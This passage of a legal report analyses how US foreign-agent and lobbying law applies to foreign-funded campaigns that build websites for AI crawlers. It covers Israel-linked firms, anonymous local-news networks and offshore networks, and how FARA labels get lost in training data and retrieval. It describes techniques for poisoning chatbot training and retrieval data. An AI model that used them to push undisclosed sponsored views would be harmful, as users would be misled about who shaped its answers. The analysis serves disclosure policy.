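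In many cases a court wouldn't have to decide the point, because the definition of a publicity agent doesn't mention the public. A firm in Ohio that publishes pages for a foreign ministry is disseminating written matter whether people or crawlers read it. Clock Tower X, the firm behind the first test case, registered under FARA for its work for Israel. Its registration doesn't settle how the law treats text written for crawlers, because the contract also covered ordinary media content for young Americans.

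The meaning of "any section of the public" matters more when the agent publishes nothing. Someone who recruits sympathetic raters to give low scores to a chatbot's criticism of a government has disseminated no information, and he may not be advising the government on public relations either. The clearest argument that FARA covers him is that he is influencing the public through the model.

### The paid publisher and its suppliers

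In the first test case, the US firm must register within ten days of becoming an agent. The ministry that pays for the websites is a foreign principal, the contract shows that the firm acts at the ministry's request, and the firm works in the United States as a publicity agent. The firm also engages in political activities if it hopes that chatbots will repeat its pages' arguments to American users. The labels on its sites do not replace registration.

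It is less certain whether the firm's suppliers must register. A US search optimisation firm, which arranges pages so that search engines and chatbots will pick them up, might say that it only adjusts headings and links. If it advises the ministry on how to present the dispute, it is probably a public-relations counsel even though it writes none of the text. That description doesn't fit well if the optimisation firm only makes the site load faster.

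Whether a web host must register is a harder question still. Storing pages and sending them to visitors is, on a literal reading, indirect dissemination. In *RM Broadcasting*, a company had to register although it neither wrote nor edited the material it carried, but it had specifically agreed to put one foreign broadcaster's programmes on air. A host that rents server space by automated sign-up to anyone with a credit card has no comparable relationship with its clients. The court in *Irish Northern Aid* tied agency to FARA's purpose of informing the public, and the public would learn very little if every host registered. A host that builds a special service for a foreign ministry would be at greater risk of having to register.

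### Networks run from abroad

The Pravda network, the model for the second test case, does not meet the statute's location requirement. The statute applies to an agent who "engages within the United States in political activities" or acts there in one of the listed roles, and people who write, translate and upload pages in Moscow do neither. Pravda's American audience meets a separate requirement, that the agent intend to influence the public "within the United States".

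A prosecutor could argue that someone who delivers pages to American screens is acting in the United States. The statute gives some support to a related argument, that a person abroad can act in the United States through someone else, because it covers anyone who does the listed work "directly or through any other person". If Pravda's operators hired a firm in Virginia to build links to their sites, the firm would be an agent, and the operators might be agents too because they worked through it.

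Without an American helper, the law has little practical effect. The operators would not register voluntarily, and the United States could not arrest them in Russia. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), the Justice Department has used sanctions and money-laundering laws against foreign bot networks and has separately charged foreign operatives under FARA, case by case. Such charges can publicise an operation, but only after the fact, and they don't produce the regular filings FARA is meant to generate.

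FARA therefore burdens a ministry that hires openly in Washington more than one that keeps its staff at home. A government that wants to avoid disclosure has a reason to do the work offshore, and web publishing makes that easy because, unlike lobbying, it can be done from anywhere.

American contractors, unlike offshore operators, are within reach of a subpoena. Offshore operators may still want to hire one who knows US politics, owns US domain names or can pass for a local editor. But the contractor may truthfully say that he didn't know who was paying. FARA's criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, so when a client hides behind a shell company, its contractor can avoid criminal liability even though nobody files a public disclosure.

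### When nobody knows the sponsor

All of this assumes that someone has identified the foreign principal. In October 2026, researchers found a large set of websites aimed at chatbots but could not tell who ran them.

Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reported on work by VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm. VisionHeight first described 37 sites in six states, then raised its count to at least 14 states and 460 pages. The sites had names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". Each state had five or six sites, some styled as news outlets and others as opinion sites, and they cited one another.

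The pages contained hundreds of slightly different statements that a named candidate was "the stronger choice" for voters who cared about housing, taxes or some other issue. Few people would read such text for long, but it closely matches the questions a voter might ask a chatbot. The operators had also set the sites to admit major US AI companies' crawlers, which many publishers block. VisionHeight mostly studied AI answers in Google's search, but it also confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search service, had cited the "Tarheel State Report" as its first source for one answer.

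In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) examined ten of the 37 sites. Each of the ten promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. When asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer and linked to the "Kalamazoo Beacon". All 16 stories that site had published were about McCann. Huo could not find or reach the operators. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied any involvement, and one of the promoted candidates, JoAnna Mendoza of Arizona, said she didn't know who was behind the sites.

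If a foreign government had paid an American firm to build this network, the firm would have to register under FARA. The sites try to influence the public on US policy by urging voters to prefer candidates on policy grounds, and the fact that they allow AI crawlers would help show what the builders intended. If a US donor paid for the network, FARA would not apply, and any duty to disclose would have to come from election law. The Regulatory Review points out that the Federal Election Commission's authority over misrepresentation covers candidates and their agents, but not political action committees.

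Fake mastheads and efforts to attract crawlers don't show whether a site's sponsor is foreign or American. Russian operators have run fake American local papers, and Sadeghi warned in Lawfare that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media. But American groups do the same. News From The States reported that One Nation, a US political group, ran at least six sites posing as local news in states with important Senate races. One was the "Peach State Post", a name easily confused with the "Peach State Bulletin". Another, the "Alaska Navigator", carried an article dated January 2026, two months before its domain was registered.

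Reporters identified One Nation's sites because the group had bought advertisements from Meta, which discloses who pays for political ads. A site that gets its readers through chatbots doesn't need to buy advertising, so this kind of evidence may become rarer.

FARA has no mechanism for identifying who is behind an anonymous website. Only the agent, who knows who the client is, has to report anything, so investigators need some other lead, such as a payment record or an informant. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher, told Huo that the ethical course would be to disclose the funding, or at least to say that the sites were linked. FARA requires neither disclosure from a site with no foreign principal.

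### Exemptions for commerce, scholarship and news

Someone who meets the whole test may still be exempt. The law exempts diplomats and some registered lobbyists, but three other exemptions matter more for web content.

The commercial exemption has two parts. The first covers "private and nonpolitical activities" that further a foreign principal's genuine trade. For example, a foreign hotel chain can pay a US firm to write pages that lead chatbots to recommend its resorts, and the firm doesn't have to register. The second covers "activities not serving predominantly a foreign interest". Under the current regulation, even political work for a foreign company can qualify if it directly furthers the company's business, isn't directed by a foreign government or political party, and doesn't directly promote the political interests of one.

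Many cases fall in between. Suppose a privately owned foreign carmaker hires a US firm to publish web pages, written for chatbots, that oppose a tariff on its cars. The pages are meant to influence Americans on US policy, but they also serve the company's sales, so the firm could probably claim the exemption. The exemption is less certain if the carmaker's government also opposes the tariff. Businesses told the department that they shouldn't lose the exemption merely because their interests coincide with a government's.

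The academic exemption covers people engaged only in "bona fide religious, scholastic, academic and scientific pursuits", or in the fine arts. It could matter for training data, because developers value large, clean collections of text and universities produce them. A US library that digitises a foreign country's poetry with a grant from that country's culture ministry should qualify. Anyone who engages in political activities for the foreign principal cannot use the exemption, so a library that compiles documents to support one side of a border dispute might not qualify. If influence through a model counts under the law, a scholar who knows that a slanted archive will train chatbots is closer to political activity than one who expects only historians to read it.

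FARA also excludes American news organisations from the definition of an agent. US citizens must own at least 80 percent of the organisation, its officers and directors must be citizens, and no foreign principal may own, direct, subsidise or finance it. The exclusion covers genuine journalism and the sale of advertisements. The department says in the Federal Register that online outlets can qualify as well as printed ones, citing a 2023 advisory opinion that treated an online platform as a news service. The "Kalamazoo Beacon" described its pages as news articles in its source code, but it would not qualify if foreign money paid for the site. In the first test case, the firm cannot use the exclusion because the ministry funds it, no matter how well it reports the dispute.

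None of the three provisions exempts a firm from registering when a foreign ministry hires it to publish political arguments. They matter when the client is a company, a foundation or a university, and when the government is only indirectly involved.

### The stalled rule and the PAID OFF Act

The Justice Department set out to revise the commercial exemption in its January 2025 proposed rule. It said that it had "grappled for years" with state-owned companies, foreign money in think tanks, and former US officials who consult for foreign states. The revised exemption would be open to nonprofits as well as businesses, but an agent would lose it in any of four situations:

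- The agent means to benefit a foreign government's or party's political or public interests.
- A foreign government or party influences the work.
- A foreign government or party is the principal beneficiary.
- The agent acts for an entity, such as a state-owned company, that a foreign government or party directs or supervises, and the work promotes that government's or party's interests.

The department would also drop "directly" from the current bar on work that "directly promotes" a government's interests, because the word had raised many questions about how direct and indirect promotion differ.

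If none of the four exclusions applied, the department would weigh all the circumstances together. It listed five factors, including how much foreign sources influence the work, whether the US laws at issue matter more to domestic or foreign interests, and whether the public already knows about the relationship between agent and principal. The public-knowledge factor could count against content aimed at models, since a carmaker's name at the foot of a web page may not appear in a chatbot's answer.

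Under this rule, the carmaker's US firm could claim the exemption if the carmaker acted alone, but it might not get it, because the department would also consider whether the work furthered a foreign company's commercial interests more than a domestic one's. The firm would certainly lose the exemption if the government had influenced the campaign, even through an intermediary. Commenters had asked for a test based purely on purpose, but the department refused because it would have to disprove people's accounts of their own motives. The rule's first exclusion still depends on intent, but only as a reason to deny the exemption. The department proposed no change to the academic exemption and noted that it had issued only five advisory opinions on the subject in seven years.

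The department has not finalized the proposal, so the regulations from 2007 remain in force. It kept the proposal when it withdrew more than fifty other rulemaking and regulatory actions in September 2025. But *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, a May 2026 review by the law firm Saul Ewing, reported that the proposal had stalled and that new FARA rules looked unlikely in the near term.

A bill before Congress, the Preventing Adversary Influence, Disinformation and Obscured Foreign Financing Act (PAID OFF Act), offers a more direct remedy. It would deny the commercial and lobbying exemptions to agents whose principals come from listed adversary countries, such as China and Russia. If the carmaker were Chinese, its US firm would then have to register, and no one would need to establish whether the Chinese government was behind the tariff pages. This rule would be easier to apply than a list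 of factors, but cruder. It would treat a private Chinese exporter like an arm of the state while leaving the exemptions open to companies from every unlisted country, including those whose governments pay for web content.

Both measures deal with people who meet FARA's basic test and then claim an exemption. Neither would cover an offshore network with no US agent or help identify the owner of the "Kalamazoo Beacon".

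### What wording about AI would change

Congress could amend the definition of political activities to say that influencing the public includes influencing it through an AI system. A firm could then no longer argue that its pages fell outside the definition because they were written for crawlers rather than people. The amendment would also make wilfulness easier to prove. Saul Ewing explains that wilfulness requires that defendants knew the law forbade what they did, and an explicit rule would make a claim of ignorance less believable.

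The addition would have the most effect on work that involves no publication, such as organising raters or flooding a chatbot with coordinated complaints. It would have less effect on websites, which the publicity agent definition already covers. It would not address location or secrecy, the main reasons the Pravda network and the 14-state network escape registration.

An amendment would need careful wording. Almost every public web page may end up in a training archive, so a rule that covered any page a model might read would not help the department identify which agents were trying to influence models. A rule based on the agent's belief or intention, like the present definition, avoids this problem. Defendants might also cite the amendment as evidence that the older text hadn't covered models, so Congress would have to state that it was clarifying the law without changing its reach.

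An easier step, which doesn't require Congress, is to ask the department for an advisory opinion. Anyone unsure whether planned work requires registration can request one, and the regulations give the department 30 days to reply once it has the information it needs. The department publishes redacted versions of these opinions, so one request from an optimisation firm with a foreign client could produce the first official answer on text written for crawlers. The opinion would state only how the department currently intends to enforce the law, and it would not bind a court. It also might not stay public. Saul Ewing notes that in 2025 the department released several opinions and then quickly removed them from its website.

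## What agents file and label, and what reaches the chatbot user

Two US firms that publish websites on behalf of Israel have registered under FARA, filed copies of their pages and labelled them. The public knows about the work mainly through those filings, but a chatbot can cite the pages without mentioning who paid for them.

### Filing and labelling duties

An agent registers by filing a statement about itself and its foreign principal, with exhibits that include any written contract and describe any oral one. It must also report later changes. People who work on the account, including subcontractors, file short forms in their own names.

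Every six months the agent must report what it did, what it received and what it spent. The statute allows another thirty days to file, so a payment can stay out of public view for seven months even if the agent files on time. Targeted Communications Global's *Supplemental Statement* (2026), from another firm working for Israel, covered the six months to March 31, but the Justice Department did not receive it until June 30.

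Informational materials have a much shorter deadline. The agent must send copies to the department within 48 hours of starting to distribute them. Each item must also carry the conspicuous statement that the department holds more information.

The statute leaves the definition of "conspicuous" to the department. The department's current regulation requires agents to mark printed material at the beginning, but requires only that a statement accompany material in other forms. Since a web page is not obviously print, a firm can argue that a line in the footer is enough.

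### Clock Tower X's contract

Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, owns Clock Tower X, a firm in Medina, Ohio. According to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), the firm signed a contract on September 8, 2025 with Havas Media Germany, a Frankfurt advertising company that manages campaigns for Israel. Clock Tower X registered ten days later, just within the statutory limit. In the work order, it promised the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is OpenAI's family of models, and "GPT framing results" evidently means changing how chatbots present a subject.

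This was one part of a much larger media campaign. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine on foreign policy, reported that the firm had to tailor at least 80 percent of its content to young Americans and reach 50 million impressions a month. The firm also promised to place its messages in the programmes of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) adds that the firm agreed to make at least 100 original items a month, such as videos and graphics, and 5,000 variants of them.

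Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reports that Parscale's firm prepared the websites with Market Brew, a search technology company it invests in. Market Brew built a simulated AI platform and tested which pages the platform would pick up. Well-sourced, tightly organised text in a factual tone did best. The team had nine sites by April 2026 and later at least eleven, including Allyvia, on the US–Israel alliance, and Justorium, on the legality of Israel's military actions. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About* reported in July that most of the sites averaged only a few hundred visitors a month.

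Because of the 48-hour rule, anyone can read the pages as the firm filed them. Allyvia's *A Strategic Power Move* (2026), an article about a proposed American nuclear plant in Israel, has a table of contents, a list of key takeaways and short sections under plain headings. In February, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an article on trade that links to a State Department report. The link still has the tracking tag that ChatGPT adds to links it gives users, so the writer probably found the report by asking ChatGPT.

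### How the sums reach $46.5 million

The contract was originally worth $6 million, although news reports usually give its value as $46.5 million. Havas was to pay the $6 million in four monthly instalments of $1.5 million to the end of 2025. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) reported that a December update raised the value to $9 million. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money to His Longtime* reported, based on a later filing, that the firm had received more than $15 million.

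In June 2026 the firm filed a new exhibit listing seven monthly payments of $4.5 million each, all described as "Digital Advertising" (Clock Tower X, 2026). The payments run from April to October and total $31.5 million. The contract is dated June 2, so two of the seven months had already passed.

On the exhibit form, the agent must "describe fully" what it does for the foreign principal. Clock Tower X wrote "Activities consistent with the registration". Elsewhere on the form, it mentioned strategic communications, planning and media services for a national campaign against antisemitism. The exhibit doesn't mention websites or chatbots, so readers have to find the 2025 contract to learn that they are part of the work.

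The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front* gives the total as $46.5 million over one year. The most likely explanation is that this adds the $15 million the firm had already received to the $31.5 million it was due to receive under the new schedule. In that case, the total is right only if the $15 million did not include the payment for April. EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* cautions that the schedule does not establish how much the firm spent.

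The total is also a poor measure of what Israel spent on influencing chatbots, although the press often presents it as one. Democracy Now!'s *Drop Site News* (2026), for example, described a $46.5 million contract for websites and blog posts aimed at chatbots. But The Intercept's breakdown of the earlier money shows that about $6 million went to SparkFire, a company whose software holds text-message conversations with Americans, and just under $5 million went to a Republican strategist's firm for media placement, polling and other work. ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) adds that the campaign also approached celebrities and influencers. The published figures don't show how much went to the websites.

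### Piro and the Hanover Institute

The Jerusalem Post examined the filings of Piro, a New York media company that also works for Israel through Havas. The original agreement, dated April 30, 2026, was for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $400,000 for video production. A July work order added $100,000 for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" for Israel's Foreign Ministry. When Piro registered in June, it listed its audience as the general public and its means of distribution as websites and short-video platforms "to be determined".

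In August the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports in large numbers. Its website looks like a think tank's, and many of its titles are questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" YAC News, a small outlet that used Claude to research and draft its article, counted 124 reports in nine days, but its figure fits with other accounts. The Jerusalem Post found more than 30 reports on each of two consecutive days, and Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* counted over 100 in little more than a week. GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged all twelve reports Responsible Statecraft tested.

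Piro filed the reports with the Justice Department as informational materials, but its agreement doesn't list influencing AI models as a purpose of the work. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that the Hanover site has an llms.txt file, which makes a site easier for language models to read. Piro also sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and its website advertises "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Piro therefore probably wrote the reports with chatbots in mind, though this doesn't prove that the client asked for it. The filings also don't show how much of the $1 million went to Hanover.

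One filed report is about a chatbot. Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) compares ChatGPT's answers to 20 versions of that question with Reddit posts. ChatGPT rejected the conspiracy theory every time, but most of the posts did not. The report is dated July 7, with an update on August 6, and the department received it on August 7. The filed copy doesn't record when the page went online. Responsible Statecraft says Hanover started publishing on August 6, which would mean Piro met the 48-hour deadline. If the report was online in July, Piro filed it almost a month late.

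### How the two firms defend the work

Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the websites to influence search results and chatbots (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war*). "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the newspaper, because the firm had disclosed the sites in its FARA filings. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said he was correcting false Iranian claims, in line with US policy. He also argued that it was ethical to ensure search engines and AI systems had accurate information. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's chief technology officer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly. In his view, the work only makes a client's facts easier for the system to find.

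Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, told Politico that the firm aimed to "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and counter misinformation about Israel. Hanover discloses on its website that it is government-funded and explains that it therefore doesn't call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". Some of its reports contradict Israeli officials. One found only weak evidence for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's claim that foreign donations to American universities have fuelled antisemitism.

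Parscale has a good answer to the charge of secrecy. FARA requires agents to register, file and label their material, but not to be impartial. It leaves readers to judge whether the pages are accurate. His answer assumes that readers see the label, but Drop Site's figures suggest that few people visit the sites. The firm built them so that people would encounter their arguments elsewhere, including in chatbot answers.

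### From the footer to the answer

On the filed Allyvia article, the label is in the footer, below the copyright line. It names Clock Tower X as the distributor and the State of Israel as the client, and it refers readers to the Department of Justice. A reader who scrolls to the bottom gets the disclosure Congress intended.

A crawler that copies the page will usually copy the footer too, because it downloads the page's code. It may miss a label that a script adds after the page loads, since some crawlers, including Common Crawl's, do not run scripts. A text crawler also can't read a label that is part of an image.

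If the page goes into training data, cleaning may remove the label. Developers commonly use software that keeps a page's main text and discards menus, footers and other standard parts. Many also delete passages that recur across pages, which would include an identical legal notice on hundreds of pages. These filters target boilerplate in general, including cookie notices and copyright lines. Even if the label remains in the data, a model may repeat an argument from the page without the notice, because its weights hold no record tying each claim to its source.

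The label is more likely to reach the user when the chatbot retrieves the page while answering. But many systems split a page into passages and give the model only those that best match the question. A notice about the Department of Justice has little in common with a question about military cooperation, so it may never reach the model. Even when a system passes on the whole page, the model may still leave the sponsor out of its answer.

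The chatbot may also use a copy of an article, and another site can copy an Allyvia article without its footer. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles and sometimes made up links. A user who clicks on a made-up link finds no label.

The Intercept points out that a user of ChatGPT or Claude would have to ask for sources, click through to Allyvia.org and scroll to the bottom to discover Israel's role. Some products show their sources without being asked, but the site's name doesn't indicate any connection to Israel.

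None of this breaks the law. FARA's labelling duty applies to the agent that distributes the material. A developer whose chatbot summarises the page isn't Israel's agent, so it has no duty under FARA to pass the label on.

### What the chatbots did

Drop Site tested whether the label reached chatbot users by asking Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered with one word, "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Clock Tower X's sites.

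Drop Site then asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, another of the sites. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mentioned that it was part of an Israeli campaign, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. This was an easier test than the question about military cooperation because it named the site, which made the site's operator more relevant to the answer. The three that mentioned the campaign may have drawn on the site's footer or on news stories. If they used news stories, FARA still helped, because journalists had learned of the sites from the filings. It would not help in this way with a labelled site that no journalist had written about.

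Other testers got mixed results.

| Test | Firm behind the sites | Chatbots that cited them | Chatbots that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, April 2026 | Clock Tower X | None | ChatGPT |
| Washington Examiner, 2026 | Clock Tower X | None | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |
| Drop Site News, July 2026 | Clock Tower X | Perplexity, Copilot | Not reported |
| Politico, August 2026 | Piro | ChatGPT | Not reported |
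| The Jerusalem Post, August 2026 | Piro | Perplexity | Claude, Gemini, Grok |

Journalists ran these spot checks with only a few questions each, enough to establish that the pages can reach users but not how often they do. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from its sites, but declined to release any data.

The evidence about training is weaker still. Drop Site News reported that disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis of chatbot queries and training data concluded that the campaign was working. Responsible Statecraft went further and wrote that Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on the sites. A citation can't show that, because a chatbot can cite a page it found seconds earlier. Finding the sites in a training archive wouldn't be enough either, as with Pravda's pages.

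The sources are also less independent of one another than they look. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy and criticises Israel's conduct, publishes Responsible Statecraft and carries the opening of Drop Site's article on its website. This connection matters more for claims about how well the campaign works than for the contract terms and payments, which anyone can check in the filings.

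### What the filings revealed and what they left out

Without FARA, Allyvia might have been as hard to trace as the "Kalamazoo Beacon", whose owner reporters never found. The filings gave journalists the client, the intermediary, the sums, the promise of "GPT framing results" and the names of people involved. Drop Site recognised two of the names on Clock Tower X's short forms and linked those people to a Republican Senate campaign in Michigan. EconoTimes noted that the link did not show that Israel had paid for or influenced the campaign's work.

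How much the public learns depends largely on what the agent chooses to write. Clock Tower X's first contract was unusually frank, but its June exhibit was much vaguer, although it covered more than five times as much money. Piro's papers contain no phrase about AI comparable to the one in Clock Tower X's first contract, so a reader searching FARA contracts for references to chatbots would have found Clock Tower X but missed Piro.

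The filings also contain little about results, because FARA requires agents to file copies of their material but not their records of its effect. The Washington Examiner reported that Clock Tower X's client would judge the firm's performance partly by "sentiment movement", meaning changes in the attitudes of the people it reached, which somebody would have to measure. If the firm also tracks how often chatbots cite its pages, as its statement to Axios suggests, those figures would be better evidence than any journalist's spot check.

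Labelling also failed in ordinary text messages. The Quincy Institute reports that Americans have received texts promoting Israel from groups with names like "Friends for Peace", with links to Clock Tower X's websites and videos. A lawyer who specialises in FARA told Responsible Statecraft that the messages should carry a disclaimer. Enforcing the existing duty would fix this without a new law.

The volume of filings is another obstacle, because someone has to read them, and an agent that uses AI to write its pages can produce and file them with little effort. A list of Clock Tower X's filings at the U.S. Department of Justice has 38 sets of informational materials from May 29 to August 2, 2026, each in its own PDF. Ten of them arrived on one day in June, and in July the firm filed roughly every other day, as expected under a 48-hour rule.

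### Proposals for better labels and filings

The Justice Department's stalled proposal of January 2025, which also covers exemptions, would update the labelling rules for online media and require labels to name the foreign principal's country. That would help readers when the principal is an obscure company, but it would have changed little in these two cases because both firms' labels already mention Israel. Moving the label from the footer to the top of the page would do more, since text at the start of an article is more likely to survive data cleaning and to be among the passages a chatbot reads.

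An earlier House bill, the Foreign Agent Disclaimer Enhancement Act, dealt with a similar problem on social media, where a disclaimer on an account may not appear when other people share its posts. The bill would have put the disclaimer on the post itself, so that it stayed there when the post was shared. Congress did not pass it. The same approach suits web pages, but it would work less well with chatbots, because a chatbot writes new text and can leave the disclaimer out.

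Getting better filing data depends partly on carrying out existing law. Since 2007, FARA has required the Attorney General to keep a free online database of registration statements and updates that the public can search, sort and download, as far as is technically practicable. Informational materials are harder to use. When software extracts the text of advertisements that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in August, some of the labels come out as gibberish, apparently because the Justice Department's "received" stamp overlaps them. In the extracted text of Clock Tower X's *Israel Had No Choice* (2026), a Justorium article from June, fragments of the label are scattered around the headline. People can usually work out the wording of such a label, but a program searching thousands of filings for the phrase "on behalf of the State of Israel" would miss it.

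Three further fixes are inferences from the two cases, and none comes from a bill or proposed rule. The simplest is for agents to file web pages as data, entering each page's address, the date it went online, the foreign principal and the full text. Researchers would have exact dates for before-and-after tests, and the department could check the 48-hour deadline automatically. The date would show whether Piro filed the Rothschild report on time. Developers could also download the list of addresses and check their search results against it, even if a page had lost its label.

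The second is to add a question about AI systems to the form. Piro's registration already had to state the audience, language and means of distribution of its material, so the form could also ask whether the agent intends the material to influence AI models or expects them to use it. Parscale signed the declaration in Clock Tower X's exhibit under penalty of perjury. A firm can fairly safely leave chatbots out of a general description, but falsely answering "no" to a direct question is riskier. The department could probably add the question without waiting for Congress.

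A yes-or-no question would soon lose its value, though, because most firms that publish online now want chatbots to find their pages. Nearly every agent might tick "yes", including one that promotes beach holidays. Agents would also need to list on the form which sites they built for this purpose, what techniques they used, and whether they measure how often chatbots cite those sites.

The third fix is a machine-readable label. The department could define a standard tag in a page's code that gives the agent, the foreign principal and the registration number. A crawler could store the tag with the text, and a chatbot could display the sponsor's name next to the link. This would take agents very little effort. Piro already provides a file to help language models read Hanover's site, and could put the disclosure there too. Agents should still keep a visible sentence at the top of the page for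 human readers, and because data cleaning can remove tags as easily as footers.

Such a tag would help users only if developers chose to display it or were legally required to. Some developers might use it to exclude every labelled site from their search results. That would protect users from some propaganda, but it would also penalise the firms that comply, while unlabelled offshore networks stayed in the results. An agent deciding whether to register would then have to weigh the risk of prosecution against losing the audience its client was paying for.

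## Contacts with AI developers

Clock Tower X and Piro published web pages, which they could file and label, but someone who asks a developer in a private conversation to change a model's answers may leave no material to file or label. US lobbying law does not treat such a request as lobbying. FARA probably covers it if a foreign government hires someone in the United States to make the request, but not if the government's own diplomats make it.

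### Why lobbying law stops at the company door

Under the LDA, a communication is a lobbying contact only if it goes to a covered official and concerns a subject listed in the U.S. Code: legislation, federal rules and policies, the running of federal programmes, or nominations that need Senate approval. A consultant's request that a developer change how its chatbot describes a disputed border meets neither condition, because the developer's staff hold no public office and the chatbot's answer is not a position of the US government.

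The law's definition of "lobbying activities" includes some work done away from officials, such as research, planning and coordination with other lobbyists in support of a contact. If the consultant was also lobbying Congress on chip exports, a meeting with the developer's lobbyists to coordinate that work could count towards the 20 percent of his time that makes someone a lobbyist, but a meeting about the chatbot's answers would not.

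No provision of the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) depends on how many people a decision affects, although a company's choice of training data may affect more people than many federal regulations do.

### Whether a developer's staff are a "section of the public"

FARA's definition of political activities is broader because it includes influencing "any section of the public within the United States". The closest authority on private meetings with companies is a U.S. Department of Justice advisory opinion, *Request for an Advisory Opinion Pursuant to 28 C.F.R. § 5.2* (2021). An advisory firm planned to work for a foreign government with two separate teams, and accepted that the team dealing with US relations had to register. The other team would present investment opportunities to business leaders, and the firm listed more than 40 US companies it might approach. The firm argued that this work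 was commercial and that it would speak only to private businesses.

The department replied that private companies are a section of the public. It counted the meetings as political activities because the firm would promote the country's economy as a whole rather than one company or transaction. It refused the commercial exemption and told the firm to register within thirty days.

Other opinions support the same conclusion. ICNL, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, summarises an opinion from October 2024 that required a foreign nonprofit's US consultant to register. The consultant's work included encouraging US companies to divest from another country's fossil fuel industry. Another opinion, described on LexBlog, treated a nonprofit's work on "product-sourcing practices" as political because those practices were a foreign government's policy. A request about a chatbot's answers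 also concerns how a business runs its own affairs.

A defendant could still argue that forty companies are a section of the public but three engineers in one office are not. The statute's history gives that argument some support. Until 1995 FARA also defined "political propaganda", and the old text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, covered attempts to influence "a recipient or any section of the public". The definition of political activities doesn't mention a recipient, so a court might conclude that it excludes approaches to a single company. Courts also don't have to follow the department's opinions. The law firm Covington & Burling warns in *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026) that FARA, read literally, could require registration for some routine business activities, and a judge worried about that may prefer the narrower reading.

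The government's better argument is that the engineers, like crawlers, are only a way to reach the chatbot's users, who are plainly a section of the public. It therefore shouldn't matter how few people attended the meeting. The influence is also harder to call remote than that of a web page, since one decision by the developer can change the answer every user gets.

A prosecutor may not need to prove an intended effect on the public. In the Justice Department's copy of the statute, the definition of an "information-service employee", a person who supplies facts about a foreign country, doesn't specify an audience. In 2021 the department applied that definition to the market analysis and other material the advisory firm would supply. A consultant who gives a developer a dossier on the border's history, or a dataset of ministry documents, fits the definition even if only one person receives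 the material.

FARA also covers a "political consultant", meaning someone who informs or advises "any other person" about a foreign country's policies or interests. The Justice Department seems to read this definition more narrowly than its literal wording, which would cover almost anyone who gives a briefing on those subjects. According to ICNL, the department decided in August 2025 that a foreign government's new national security adviser would not be a political consultant as long as the advice did not concern US policy or dealing with the United States.

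Some work involving companies falls outside FARA. FARA.us's *FARA Advisory Opinion Index* describes a law firm that Iraq's embassy wanted to hire for advice on contracts and disputes with US companies. The firm said it would not lobby or help the embassy build relationships with other US institutions, and the Justice Department found that none of the proposed work was on the statute's list of covered activities. Checking the terms of a foreign ministry's chatbot subscription would presumably fall outside FARA too.

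### The embassy request

In the third test case, diplomats in Washington write to a developer in their own government's name. Under the U.S. Code, accredited diplomats don't have to register as long as they do only what the State Department recognises as part of their functions. Explaining a government's position to a company is ordinary embassy work, so the exemption almost certainly applies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the exemption covers only the diplomat personally, not an office or bureau.

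Other officials and embassy staff have narrower exemptions, which exclude anyone who works as a public-relations counsel, publicity agent or information-service employee. They must also file a form with the State Department about their status. An accredited press attaché can therefore send ministry documents to a developer without registering, but a locally hired press assistant who does the same might have to register. An official who emails a developer from the ministry at home probably needs no exemption, because he isn't acting within the United States.

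The LDA similarly doesn't count communications from foreign officials acting in their official capacity as lobbying contacts, even when they write to a US senator. This exception is somewhat reasonable because diplomats say who they are, so the recipient can judge the message accordingly. The chatbot's users don't have that information, and neither statute requires the embassy or the developer to give it to them.

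### The private consultant

FARA deals best with the fourth test case, in which a ministry hires a consultant in the United States to promote its publications to a developer. The consultant probably engages in political activities, and he is also an information-service employee if he supplies material about the country. He can't use the commercial exemption, because his work is political. He can't use the exemption for LDA registrants either, because it excludes agents of foreign governments and political parties.

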